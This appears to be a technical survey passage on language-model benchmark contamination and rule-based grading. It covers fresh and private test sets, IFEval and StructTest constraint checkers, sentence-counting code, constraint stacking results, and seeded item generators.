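Suppose the task is to multiply two three-digit numbers, with all 810,000 possible problems equally likely, and the benchmark contains 1,000 of them. Model A multiplies correctly. Model B is a lookup table that stores the 1,000 benchmark answers and writes 0 for everything else. Both score 100%, but B's true accuracy is about 0.12%. The evaluator sees the same outputs from both models, so must give them the same accuracy estimate. Even the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 50%, is wrong by about 50 points for each model.

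The theorem shows that the outputs alone can't guarantee that a score is right. It doesn't show that every contaminated score is badly wrong, because the proof, according to Talwar, relies on a very adversarial developer, and real language models aren't lookup tables, as their performance on GSM1k shows.

Accurate evaluation is possible when a few inputs make up nearly all of D, because then a(n) is small. In Talwar's example, many passengers will ask a transit agency's chatbot "How much is a monthly pass?", and a memorised answer, if correct, is as useful to them as any other. Removing the question from the test because it appears online would be a mistake. However, if k inputs cover nearly all of D, relying on seen items requires very roughly k times as many items as a fresh test of the same precision.

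### Fresh inputs and free answers

A fresh random sample with correct answers solves the problem for any distribution. The number of items needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of D. About 1,000 items give a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The lookup table would probably contain one or two of 1,000 new multiplication problems.

The answers are usually the expensive part of a test set. For GSM1k, a second person solved each of the 2,108 draft problems without seeing the first answer, and the researchers discarded about a third because the two answers differed.

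Talwar also studied what an evaluator can do with fresh inputs that have no known answers. Some tasks have a regular structure that lets a program check a model's outputs against each other. For example, if a model is meant to multiply any number by a fixed constant, its outputs should satisfy f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any x and r. The evaluator can test this with random values of r, and memorised benchmark answers won't help the model pass. But a model that consistently multiplies by the wrong constant will also pass, so the evaluator still needs some correct answers. Talwar's results of this kind cover a few families of simple mathematical functions, and most language tasks have no such structure.

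A rule avoids the difficulty because a program that counts the sentences in one summary can also count them in a summary of any new article. In one of Talwar's examples, a program checks whether a web address given by a model exists. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a program computed the answers to the arithmetic problems. In each case, a fresh input is as good as one that a person has labelled, and using it takes almost no extra work.

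The guarantee covers only the property that the rule tests, on inputs like those in the sample. A thousand fresh news articles give a good estimate of how often a model writes five sentences about a news article, but they don't show whether it would do so for a legal document.

### Four levels of exposure

How much a rule helps therefore depends on what was in the model's training data. The table uses the prompt "Summarise this article in exactly five sentences".

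| What the model has seen | Example | Does a rule remove the advantage? | Do a rule and fresh items remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | The reference summary from an answer key | Yes | Yes |
| The item | The same article and prompt | No | Yes |
| The constraint template | "Exactly N sentences", with other articles and other numbers | No | No |
| The task family | Thousands of summaries of set lengths, from the program that makes the test | No | No |

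A rule removes the first advantage because there is no key to leak, but only for the part of the grade that the rule decides. StructTest's maths questions come from GSM8K, so a model can still remember the number and only has to present it in the required style.

If the test items stay the same, a model can memorise passing answers even when there is no answer key. For example, if somebody publishes a five-sentence summary of the test article, a model trained on that summary can repeat it and pass. A fixed set of prompts, such as IFEval's 541, is vulnerable to this. Using new articles prevents it, unless they are light rewrites of old ones.

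A benchmark with new test items can still use constraint types that are already public. LiveBench's instruction-following questions, for example, give the model a recent *Guardian* article and ask for a summary, a paraphrase, a simpler version or a story. Each prompt adds two to five constraints from 16 of IFEval's 25 types. These types have been public since 2023, so a developer can train a model to satisfy them using any articles.

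Exposure to a task family is broader, because the model has practised the whole kind of item. Half of the MuSR benchmark, for example, was new to Olmo 3, but the score on that half still rose by 20 points. An evaluator who tested only on fresh MuSR items would have had no reason to doubt the higher score.

That score is correct in one sense, since the model did get better at MuSR questions. Memorised answers and items inflate a score even as a measure of performance on the benchmark's own kind of task. Practice on a template or task family leaves the score accurate for that task but can make it a poor guide to anything else. A company that only needs five-sentence summaries loses nothing if the model has practised writing them, but a researcher who uses sentence counts to measure "instruction following" may be badly misled. Talwar's theorem doesn't address this, because it takes the distribution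 as given.

The researcher needs constraints that the model hasn't practised, or a different test of the same ability. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on the main benchmark alone suggests that the model has learned only that kind of item.

### Private, renewed and cryptographic tests

Evaluators who still need an answer key can protect it in other ways, most commonly by keeping the whole test private, as Zhang and colleagues did at first with GSM1k. They promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Until then, outsiders had to trust that they had written sound problems, graded the answers correctly and reported every score honestly.

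Zhang and colleagues also had to trust the model companies, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers means sending it the problems. They could say only that they believed companies don't usually train on such data, so they kept some extra problems out of the test as a precaution. Private tests can also leak through break-ins or repeated use, and Talwar doubts that anyone but a large institution can keep one secure.

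LiveBench counters memorisation by regularly replacing its questions. Its 18 tasks cover six areas, including maths, coding and data analysis, and an answer key or a program grades every question. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole test changes roughly every six months. The newest questions stay private for a month, so a lookup table of every published question and its answer could still get about five-sixths of the test right, but it would fail on the newest part. Anyone who suspects memorisation can compare a model's results on the old and new questions once the new ones are published.

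The public has to trust LiveBench's maintainers to keep writing questions and rerunning models. White and colleagues limit the list to 40 to 50 models to keep this feasible. The public also has to trust that a new question is new to the model. A recent date doesn't prove that, because a question from last month's competition may closely resemble an old one.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, make the same point about dates, but use new text in a way that needs no questions or answers. They measure how well a model predicts recently published articles, fiction and code. If the model gives a text the probability p, then

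compression rate = −log₂ p / (size of the text in bits)

A lower rate means better prediction. In July 2026 the open model Gemma-4-31B averaged 6.00% across 14 types of text. The test requires access to the model's probabilities and measures prediction, not whether a model can follow an instruction.

Cryptography can reduce how much people have to trust the organiser of a private test. In *TRUCE* (2024), the organiser publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the contents of the test without revealing them. Auditors inspect the test, and the organiser later gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the evaluation used the test the auditors approved and discloses nothing else. Secure hardware can provide the same assurance more easily. The public still relies on the auditors' judgement of the questions, and on any secure hardware the organiser uses.

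*P^4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) publishes its problems and keeps only the answers private. The model's provider submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answers are correct, which anyone can verify without learning the answers. One of the two kinds of problem is the discrete logarithm, such as finding x when 3ˣ = 13 in arithmetic modulo 17. The answer is 4, which is quick to check, but finding the answer is extremely hard when the numbers are very large. The method works only for questions whose answers a rule can check. The proof alone also doesn't show that the language model found the answers. The provider could have used an ordinary equation-solving program instead, so the public has to trust that it didn't.

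When the item generator and checker are public, very little has to stay secret. The evaluator chooses a random seed after the developer has finished the model, generates the test and then publishes the seed. Anyone can recreate the items, read the rule and regrade the outputs, or run a new test with a new seed. The disadvantage is that a developer can generate as many training items as it likes with the same generator.

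## Turning an instruction into a rule

Writing a checker means replacing an ordinary instruction with a definition that leaves nothing to judgement. For example, a program can't check whether a paragraph has five sentences until someone defines what counts as a sentence, even though most people would agree on the answer.

### IFEval's constraints

Zhou and colleagues excluded instructions such as "write with a funny tone" from IFEval because it is unclear what counts as following them. They chose 25 types of constraint, which fall into nine groups.

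| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Use a given word N times |
| Language | Write the whole response in a given language |
| Length | Write at least N words |
| Content | Add a postscript |
| Format | Use exactly N bullet points |
| Combination | Give two responses, separated by six asterisks |
| Letter case | Use lowercase only |
| Start and end | Finish with a given phrase |
| Punctuation | Use no commas |

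Each type of instruction is a template with blanks, so the word limit can be 350 in one prompt and 450 in another. Some templates also contain the definition that the checker uses. For example, one tells the model to separate paragraphs with three asterisks, so the checker only has to split the text there.

To build the 541 prompts, the researchers first attached one to three random constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". This alone would have produced repetitive prompts and some contradictory ones, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. They therefore used a language model to identify illogical prompts for removal and reword the rest, then checked and edited the results by hand. The rewording matters because a model may have learned to follow one phrasing of a constraint but not others.

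In a sample item from Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the benchmark for UK AISI's Inspect software, the model must summarise the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have at least 300 words, at least three highlighted sections and no commas. Three small programs check these requirements, but they don't check whether the history is accurate.

### StructTest's tasks and rules

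Chen and colleagues define each kind of StructTest item as a pair:

⟨domain task, format rules⟩

The domain task is the work the model has to do, such as summarising a document or tracing a program, and the format rules specify the form its answer must take.

In the benchmark's other three rules for summaries, as in the earlier formula for sentence counts, y is the output and N is the number in the prompt.

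| Format | The answer scores 1 if | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | count(S in y) = N | S is the bullet symbol |
| Numbered points | M = N, and line i starts with the number i, for every i from 1 to N | M is the number of lines |
| Questions | every question in Q appears in y, and every line starts with a question in Q | Q is the set of what, why, who, when and where questions |

Any other answer scores 0. The questions can come in any order.

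Taken literally, the first two formulas would reject some good answers. If the bullet symbol is an asterisk, each bold phrase adds four to the count, because Markdown, a common way of formatting plain text with symbols, puts two asterisks on each side of bold text. The paper's sample answer for numbered points has blank lines between them, so M must leave out empty lines. A program that compares only the first character of each line would also fail every list of ten or more points. Anyone who reuses a benchmark should therefore read its code as well as its formulas.

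These tasks make up the Easy summarisation set. Tasks in the Hard set combine two formats, either by fixing the number of sentences in each point or by adding sub-points that start with a tab.

The code-editing tasks require an exact match with a program that the checker builds, so the prompt has to specify every detail. For the print-statement task, it gives a template and rules for awkward cases. The model should print a variable again if it gets a new value, ignore loop variables, and add nothing if there are no new variables. Some details are still unclear. The template has a colon where Python needs a comma, and the worked example doesn't show the correct form because it never prints two variables at once. In the sample item, the only assignments give new values to a function's argument, and the prompt doesn't specify whether arguments count.

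In one sample item, the model has to rename the variable `i` to `index_var`. When the checker builds the expected program, it must replace only whole names, because replacing every letter i would turn `if` into `index_varf`.

A checker that grades the test inputs a model writes for a program has to execute text from the model, so it should run in an isolated environment where it can't damage anything. In another code task, the model traces a program without running it and states its output, which must match the real output exactly. Easy items can require the outputs for several inputs. Hard items use one simple input, partly because some of the available inputs contain millions of numbers.

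The web-page tasks use HTML, which marks each part of a page with a pair of tags, such as `<p>` and `</p>` around a paragraph. The prompt specifies how many tags of each kind go inside each other tag. An answer passes if the counts are right at every level and every opening tag has a closing one. Because the tags are nested, the counts multiply. With two of everything inside the outer `html` tag, the page needs eight paragraphs (two in each of two `div` blocks in each of two bodies) and 41 pairs of tags in total, and with five of everything it needs 461 pairs.

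A valid web page has only one body, and browsers repair pages with more than one. A checker that parsed HTML the way a browser does would discard the second body of a correct answer and mark the answer wrong, so this task needs a parser that makes no repairs.

The Easy maths tasks are the GSM8K questions with seven answer styles described earlier. The Hard set adds five ways of laying out the working, such as JSON or steps with bold headings, and a permitted range for the number of steps. The Hard set has 20 combined formats.

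### From full stops to sentences

The simplest rule for "Summarise this article in exactly five sentences" passes any answer with five full stops. Suppose a model writes:

> Sure, here is a five-sentence summary.
>
> Dr. Lee tested the drug on 1,200 patients. Blood pressure fell by 4.5 points on average. Was the effect large? It was, e.g. compared with older drugs. The trial ends in May.

A person would count five sentences in the summary. The table shows the count from each version of the rule, which includes the changes in the rows above it.

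| Version of the rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Count full stops | 9 |
| Count full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but only before a space or line break or at the end | 8 |
| Require a capital letter next, unless the text ends there | 7 |
| Skip the full stops in a list of known abbreviations | 6 |
| Leave out the preamble | 5 |

The second version handles decimals, which are common in some kinds of text. One of StructTest's sample answers, about X-rays from galaxies, contains five.

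Some of these fixes cause new errors. If "U.S." is on the list of abbreviations, the program misses the end of the first sentence in "Sales fell in the U.S. They rose elsewhere." If it isn't, the program finds a false ending in "the U.S. Senate". Ready-made sentence splitters have similar limits. The manual page for one of them, Debian's *Lingua::EN::Sentence*, lists rules for abbreviations, decimals and ellipses, but notes that the program can't detect some valid endings, such as a full stop after "the answer is X".

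A splitter can also learn abbreviations from data. Punkt, which is widely used, builds a statistical model of abbreviations and of words that start sentences (Willy, Bird and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.tokenize.punkt*). Davis (2012) tried it and found that it made mistakes on "e.g.", "i.e." and numbered lists. *Sentence Boundary Detection* (Read, Dridan and colleagues, 2012) reviewed many splitters and found that researchers knew little about how well they worked on different kinds of text. A splitter that works on news may therefore do worse on scientific papers. The benchmark's records should include the splitter's version number, since an update could change old verdicts.

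Other languages need their own rules. Chinese sentences end with a different full stop and have no space after it, so the rule above would find no sentences in most Chinese text. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in Chinese and English, uses paired checkers. To measure length, the English version counts words separated by spaces, and the Chinese version counts characters, treating a run of digits as one character.

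Five bullet points without full stops could count as five sentences or none, so the easiest solution is to forbid lists. Models also sometimes wrap an answer in a code fence, a pair of lines with three backticks each. A program that checks for a full stop at the very end would then miss the one that ends the answer.

A usable checker in Python might look like this:

```python
import re

def five_sentences(answer):
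    parts = re.findall(r"<summary>(.*?)</summary>", answer, re.S)
    if len(parts) != 1:
        return False
    text = re.sub(r"^`{3}.*$", "", parts[0], flags=re.M).strip()
    if re.search(r"^\s*([-*•]|#+|\d+\.)\s", text, re.M):
        return False
    text = re.sub(r"\b(Dr|Mr|Ms|Mrs|vs|e\.g|i\.e|et al)\.", r"\1", text)
    ends = re.findall(r"[.!?]+[\"')]*(?=\s+[\"'(]*[A-Z0-9]|$)", text)
    return len(ends) == 5
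```

The rule for "exactly five sentences" takes the text between two tags, removes any code fence, rejects lists and headings, deletes the full stop after any of eight known abbreviations, and counts the sentence endings. It will still miscount some answers. IFEval's sentence constraint sets a minimum, a maximum or an approximate number, so a miscount by one matters only near the limit. When the rule requires exactly five, any miscount of a correct answer fails it.

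### Telling the model about the rule

This code contains several decisions that a model can't guess from "exactly five sentences". The test is fair only if the prompt states them.

| What the code does | What the prompt should add |
|---|---|
| Reads only the text between the tags | "Put the summary between `<summary>` and `</summary>`." |
| Fails an answer with a list or heading | "Write one paragraph, with no lists or headings." |
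| Counts only endings with standard punctuation | "End every sentence with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark." |
| Handles only eight abbreviations | "Don't use abbreviations that contain full stops." |
| Counts each sentence in a quotation | "Don't quote whole sentences." |

StructTest's summary prompts name the same tags, and several also tell the model not to write introductory comments.

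Each added requirement gives the model another way to fail. A model that writes five good sentences but omits the tags gets no credit, so the score now partly measures whether it includes the tags. The test builder could soften this by grading the whole reply when the tags are missing. More generally, the prompt should clarify any point that two careful readers could interpret differently, and the code should accept harmless variations.

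*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) follows a similar policy, "strict on intent, lenient on cosmetic markup". Its checkers accept headings in any letter case and any symbol as a list marker, and strip a code fence from around JSON. The policy resulted from a pilot audit that reversed 8.0% of verdicts, which is larger than the gap between many pairs of competing models.

### Strict and loose scoring

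IFEval handles harmless variations by grading every answer twice. Suppose an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last sentence in bold. A plain text comparison fails the email because of the asterisks. The strict score keeps that verdict. For the loose score, the program applies three edits:

1. Remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic text.
2. Remove the first line, which may be something like "Sure, here it is:".
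3. Remove the last line, which may be something like "Hope it helps."

Using every combination of these edits, including none, gives eight versions of the answer. The constraint counts as met if any version passes.

In 2023, loose scoring raised the share of prompts on which GPT-4 met every constraint from 76.89% to 79.30%. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller model from Google, the share rose from 43.07% to 46.95%. Some of the extra passes may be wrong. For example, a 108-word answer passes a 100-word limit if removing its first line cuts at least eight words, even if that line is part of the content. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose score to supplement the strict one. A checker that removes lines should also reject empty text, because otherwise a one-line answer full of commas could pass a "no commas" rule once its only line is removed.

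The strict score is better if another program will read the output. Most programs will reject a JSON file that starts with "Sure, here it is:", though the phrase does no harm to a human reader.

### Combining constraints

When a prompt contains several constraints, the grader can report the share that the model met or give credit only if it met them all. The second method is much harsher. If a model meets each of five constraints 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all five with probability

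0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

With 20 such constraints, the figure is 36%. To meet all 20 in 90% of answers, the model would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. A model that misreads a prompt may break several constraints at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer answers and raises the all-or-nothing score. With five constraints each met 95% of the time, that score can range from 75%, if no two failures share an answer, to 95%, if every failure falls on the same answers.

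IFEval reports accuracy for whole prompts and for individual constraints, each with strict and loose scoring, so every model has four results. GPT-4 scored 76.89% (strict) and 79.30% (loose) on whole prompts, and 83.57% and 85.37% on individual constraints. Inspect Evals averages the four, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. Anyone comparing published IFEval scores needs to know how each one was calculated.

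The all-or-nothing score suits applications where one failure spoils the result, such as producing a form that another program has to read. The share of constraints met is more informative for weak models, whose all-or-nothing scores may all be close to zero.

### StructTest's results

Chen and colleagues tested 17 models, running the commercial ones in November and December 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the four best models and two weaker ones.

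| Model | Overall | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.76% | 82.42% | 67.10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.52% | 85.16% | 61.88% |
| GPT-4o | 73.16% | 89.04% | 57.29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.62% | 91.55% | 53.69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.27% | 61.75% | 14.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.20% | 46.05% | 28.35% |

DeepSeek-R1 ranked first because of its results on the Hard tasks, although it had the lowest Easy score of the top four. The overall scores also correlated strongly with scores on two established benchmarks, though a correlation doesn't show that the tests measure the same ability.

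In summarisation, models struggled mostly when formats were combined. Every model wrote the right number of numbered points at least 86% of the time, perhaps because it could tell from the numbers when to stop. When each point also had to contain a set number of sentences, Mistral-7B's score fell from 99.67% to 27.50%. Indented sub-points were harder still, and eight of the 17 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, scored below 9% on them.

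GPT-4o scored 70.25% when it had to control both the number of bullet points and their length. Scoring is all-or-nothing, so a model that got 96% of individual points right would score about 70% on outputs with eight points, if its failures were independent. GPT-4o's errors also rose sharply once a summary needed more than 20 sentences.

On the simple sentence-count task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.83%, well ahead of GPT-4o (82.92%) and Claude 3 Opus (65.58%), although both are much stronger models in general. The stronger models may have been worse at stopping after N sentences, or they may have used more abbreviations from the scientific papers among the source documents, whose periods a sentence splitter can count as sentence endings. Telling which explanation is right would require reading the failed answers.

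Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% on the Easy HTML tasks, where each count in the prompt was between 2 and 5. On the Hard tasks, with counts up to 12, no model scored above 67%. GPT-4o made more errors as the total number of tags grew, especially when they were deeply nested. In the code tasks, no model scored above 6.03% at writing valid inputs for long programs. In maths, GPT-4o's error rate ranged from zero in four of the 20 Hard formats to 84% in the worst one. It often gave the right number in the wrong format, so a low score on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean weak maths.

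### Stacks of constraints and impossible pairs

StructTest's summary tasks combine at most two formats, and IFEval's prompts contain up to three constraints. Benchmarks from 2026 combine many more. Anand and Chattaraj wrote 22 constraints with deterministic checkers, drew random stacks of 1 to 20 of them, and added the stacks to requests for advice. For each stack size, they used 30 stacks and 10 requests.

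| Model | Constraints met, 1 in the prompt | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 20.0% |

These figures are shares of constraints met, so the decline means the models obeyed each constraint less often when there were more of them. An all-or-nothing score could fall as constraints were added even if the models obeyed each one just as often.

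Part of the decline was unavoidable because some constraints contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj count 15 contradictory pairs among the 231 pairs of constraints, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". They left these pairs in the random stacks, arguing that nobody screens real prompts for contradictions either. A stack of 20 constraints contains about 12 of the 15 pairs on average.

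Conflicts between instructions make the scores hard to interpret. The instruction to output valid JSON conflicts with nine others, and a stack of 20 instructions that includes it also includes about eight of those nine. A model therefore fails about eight constraints if it obeys the JSON instruction, but only one if it ignores it. GPT-5-mini may have scored low partly because it obeyed this instruction. In one example with eight constraints, it wrote valid JSON and failed four of the other seven.

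Whether a pair is impossible can also depend on the checker. JSON can be all lowercase and can pass a check for a title of at most ten words, though Anand and Chattaraj say the JSON output made all four of those constraints impossible, including these two. The checker treats the first line as the title, so JSON that starts with a line containing only a bracket would pass. GPT-5-mini failed the title check because it had put all its JSON on one line.

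Other pairs are possible but still cause trouble. To find them, the researchers calculated

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

where P is the share of answers that meet a constraint. The result is zero if the two constraints have no effect on each other and negative if they interfere. About 12% of the possible pairs interfered more than chance would explain, although the paper's confidence interval runs only from 4.6% to 11.6%. No answer met both "exactly five bullet points" and a requirement for a section on assumptions, perhaps because models list their assumptions as bullet points too.

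The layout of the prompt also matters. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack of instructions as a checklist grouped by type, with a note on which takes priority in a conflict. On stacks of eight or more, the rewritten prompts raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11.0 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3, but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet's.

Test builders can check in several ways that a prompt's constraints can all be met together. If there are few constraints, they can check every pair by hand, although three constraints may conflict even if each pair is compatible. A language model can screen the combinations, as in IFEval, but may miss some conflicts. Xiao and colleagues had a model answer each new prompt and kept the prompt only if the answer passed every checker. One passing answer proves that the constraints are compatible, at least as the checkers define them.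 However, this method also discards prompts that are possible but too hard for that model, which makes the benchmark easier. A person could write passing answers for the hardest prompts to avoid this.

### Constraints on part of an answer

In IFEval, every checker reads the whole response. Real instructions often apply to only one part of a document, such as an instruction to include a table in section 3 or to write the summary in another language. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIFT-Bench, a benchmark of 784 such tasks. The model receives a topic, an outline and separate constraints for each section, then drafts a document. A program finds each section by its heading and passes only that section's text to the checker, so the prompt requires the headings to match the outline exactly.

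Code checks requirements such as language, word counts and letter case, and a model judge checks content. The score for a document is

0.1 × (share of structure constraints met) + 0.9 × (share of other constraints met)

where the structure constraints cover the outline. Unlike all-or-nothing scoring, this gives partial credit. It also means that a response with perfect headings and little else earns a low score.

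The outlined prompts contain up to 80 constraints, but the strongest models still scored well on them. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and Kimi K3 0.95, while the small GPT-5 nano averaged 0.59. Goldstein and colleagues also wrote "flat" prompts, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole text, as in IFEval. These had far fewer constraints, but GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.71 on them and Kimi K3 0.84. Nearly every model still scored lower on flat prompts when the researchers compared only prompts with ten or fewer constraints. Flat prompts may be harder because each constraint applies to the whole text, but layout may also matter, since they put the constraints in running text while the outlined prompts list them as bullet points under each section.

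Dividing a document into sections also lets an evaluator measure density, the number of constraints on one section, separately from the total number in the document. Goldstein and colleagues held one section's constraints fixed and added more to other sections. Each step up in the total lowered the fixed section's score by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, the weaker model.

The system doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another. In the paper's example, a section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times, although the German word is "Turnier". A model can satisfy both by putting the English word into German sentences, which nobody would want in a real document.

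### Rules for code style

Programmers already use deterministic checkers called linters, which report lines of code that break a style rule. For *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from the more than 800 rules in Ruff, a popular Python linter. They merged overlapping rules and dropped niche ones, then removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. They also added constraints on the text around the code, which brought the final set to 30. One constraint limits line length, for example to 79 or 88 characters, and another limits the number of branches in a function.

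The researchers added five constraints to each problem in two existing programming benchmarks. A language model picked the constraints from a shuffled list, skipping any that were irrelevant or contradicted an earlier choice. The best of 31 models met all five on 46.75% of the problems in one benchmark and 40.95% in the other. If failures were independent and equally common for each constraint, a model that met each one about 86% of the time would meet all five on 46.75% of problems.

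Both benchmarks came with tests of whether the code works, so the researchers could also measure what the style rules cost:

functional regression = (S₀ − S_k) / S₀

where S₀ is the share of problems solved without style rules and S_k is the share solved with k of them. On the benchmark of everyday programming tasks, the average loss grew from 2.48% with one rule to 5.76% with five. When the model first wrote the program and then received the five rules one at a time, it followed more of them, but the loss grew to 9.31%. A benchmark that checked only style would have ranked the second method higher and missed the additional broken programs.

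## Generating fresh items that a program can check

An item generator is a program that takes a few parameters and a random seed and returns a new problem, together with whatever the checker needs. It requires no outside material. By contrast, a rule can grade a summary of any new article, but somebody has to find the articles.

*RLVE* (2025), which uses such programs to train models, divides each one into a prompt template with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks, and a verifier that grades the reply. In its example, the task is to sort a list, and a difficulty setting controls the list's length.

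### From a seed to a verdict

Sorting a list has only one right answer, but many puzzles, such as "Choose numbers from this list that add up to the target," have several.

The parameters specify the kind of item, here six different numbers from 2 to 40 and a target from 41 to 80. The seed fixes the random choices, so the same seed always gives the same item. Suppose the program draws 7, 12, 19, 23, 31 and 38, with a target of 50. It first checks that the puzzle has a solution by trying all 57 combinations of two or more numbers. Three of them add up to 50: 12 + 38, 19 + 31 and 7 + 12 + 31. The prompt then gives the model the list, the target and the answer format. A parser extracts the numbers from the reply, and the checker tests them.

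```python
import random, re
from itertools import combinations

def make_item(seed, count=6, largest=40):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    while True:
        numbers = rng.sample(range(2, largest + 1), count)
        target = rng.randint(largest + 1, 2 * largest)
        if any(sum(c) == target
               for size in range(2, count + 1)
               for c in combinations(numbers, size)):
            return numbers, target

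def check(reply, numbers, target):
    found = re.findall(r"<answer>([\d,\s]+)</answer>", reply)
    if len(found) != 1:
        return False
    chosen = [int(n) for n in re.findall(r"\d+", found[0])]
    return (len(chosen) == len(set(chosen))
            and set(chosen) <= set(numbers)
            and sum(chosen) == target)
```

The checker accepts all three solutions, whereas an answer key with only one of them would reject the other two.

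Trying every combination becomes slow with long lists. The generator can instead pick some of the numbers first and use their sum as the target, which guarantees a solution without a search. But this makes the items easier on average, because targets with more solutions come up more often. With the list above, a target of 50 would be three times as likely as a target with only one solution.

Published results should include the seed, parameters and code version, because changing any of them can change the items.

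Testing a model's answer directly also works for much harder problems. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics. For half of them, the model must produce an object such as a colouring or a tiling, which is tested by a Python program written for that problem. Each program had to accept a known correct construction before the problem was included. A program that accepted everything would also pass this test, so the researchers had people inspect the code as well. A model judge still grades the written proofs.

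### Libraries of generators

The *REASONING GYM* library contains more than 100 task generators for areas such as algebra, logic and graph theory, and lets the user adjust the difficulty. Developers train models on libraries like this one, as *TRON* (2026) describes, so a model may already have been trained on the same type of task.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built the generators in *BEYONDBENCH* for testing. The benchmark has 29 easy tasks, such as sorting or finding a median; five medium tasks, which ask for the next term of a number sequence; and ten hard tasks, such as Sudoku. The medium and hard tasks come in 117 variations.

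For many of the hard tasks, a solver lists every solution to a new puzzle. The program skips puzzles with no solution and otherwise accepts any answer on the list. In N-Queens, for example, the model must place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no queen attacks another. An 8-by-8 board has 92 solutions.

The program also estimates how long the answer will be. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 12 tokens a move, eight disks need 3,060 tokens and ten need 12,276. If the estimate is more than 85% of the model's output limit, the program multiplies the puzzle's size by 0.8, rounds down and tries again. A model with a short limit could therefore get easier puzzles, so evaluators should report results for each size separately.

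Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, all of them now old. The table shows four.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with tools | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8% | 46.5% | 27.2% |

In the main ranking, GPT-5 leads GPT-OSS-120B, the best open model, by 12 points on the Hard tasks. But GPT-5 could use tools, including one for running code, and apparently the open models couldn't. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 9 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B.

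Scores often fell sharply as puzzles grew. Models solved 80–90% of 4-by-4 Sudokus and under 10% of 9-by-9 ones. Explaining the method in the prompt helped only a little, raising GPT-OSS-120B's score on seven-disk Tower of Hanoi from 18.4% to 24.2%.

One of the Medium results looks like a fault in the test. On geometric sequences, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several weaker models all scored exactly 60%, with a standard deviation of 48.99 points across variants. A model gets those figures when it scores 100% on three-fifths of the variants and 0% on the rest. Almost every model also got exactly 60% for following the answer format, even models that solved few of the problems. The prompt, generator or parser most likely failed on the remaining variants, which would cap every model's Medium score at 92%. Test builders should check the results for each variant and investigate any that every model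 fails.

### Turning existing questions into generators

Srivastava and colleagues report that models scoring over 90% on GSM8K score only about 50% on the paper's generated tasks, and take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks overstate ability. But the generated tasks differ from GSM8K's, so the gap may have little to do with memorisation. New versions of the GSM8K questions give a fairer comparison.

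In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write these versions as programs. In their simplest example, Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, and the question is how many she has left. GPT-5 writes a template with blanks for the names and numbers, a generator that picks suitable values, and a program that computes the answer, n − k, where n is the number of apples Alice starts with and k is the number she gives away. Given the original numbers, the program must return the original answer, 3. This check catches many mistakes, but a program that wrongly computed k + 1 would also pass, because 2 + 1 is also 3.

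The researchers therefore had six experts solve a sample of the new questions without seeing the code. The experts accepted all 220 competition-level items, but 11 of these only restated the original question because GPT-5 hadn't produced a valid program. The experts found no errors in the other 209, so the true error rate is probably below 1.4%, or below 2.0% if each program counts only once. Writing the programs cost about $100 for all 1,319 GSM8K questions and about $11 for each AIME question.

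Sixteen models then answered each question five times.

| Benchmark | Original questions | New versions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME papers. They may have memorised the original problems, or the new numbers may have made the problems harder, since competition authors choose numbers that work out neatly. The results for Beyond-AIME count against the second explanation, because its problems are at least as hard as AIME's and went through the same process, but fewer people use them. The drop was also about twice as large on the older AIME paper as on the newer one, and this held when two other models wrote the programs.

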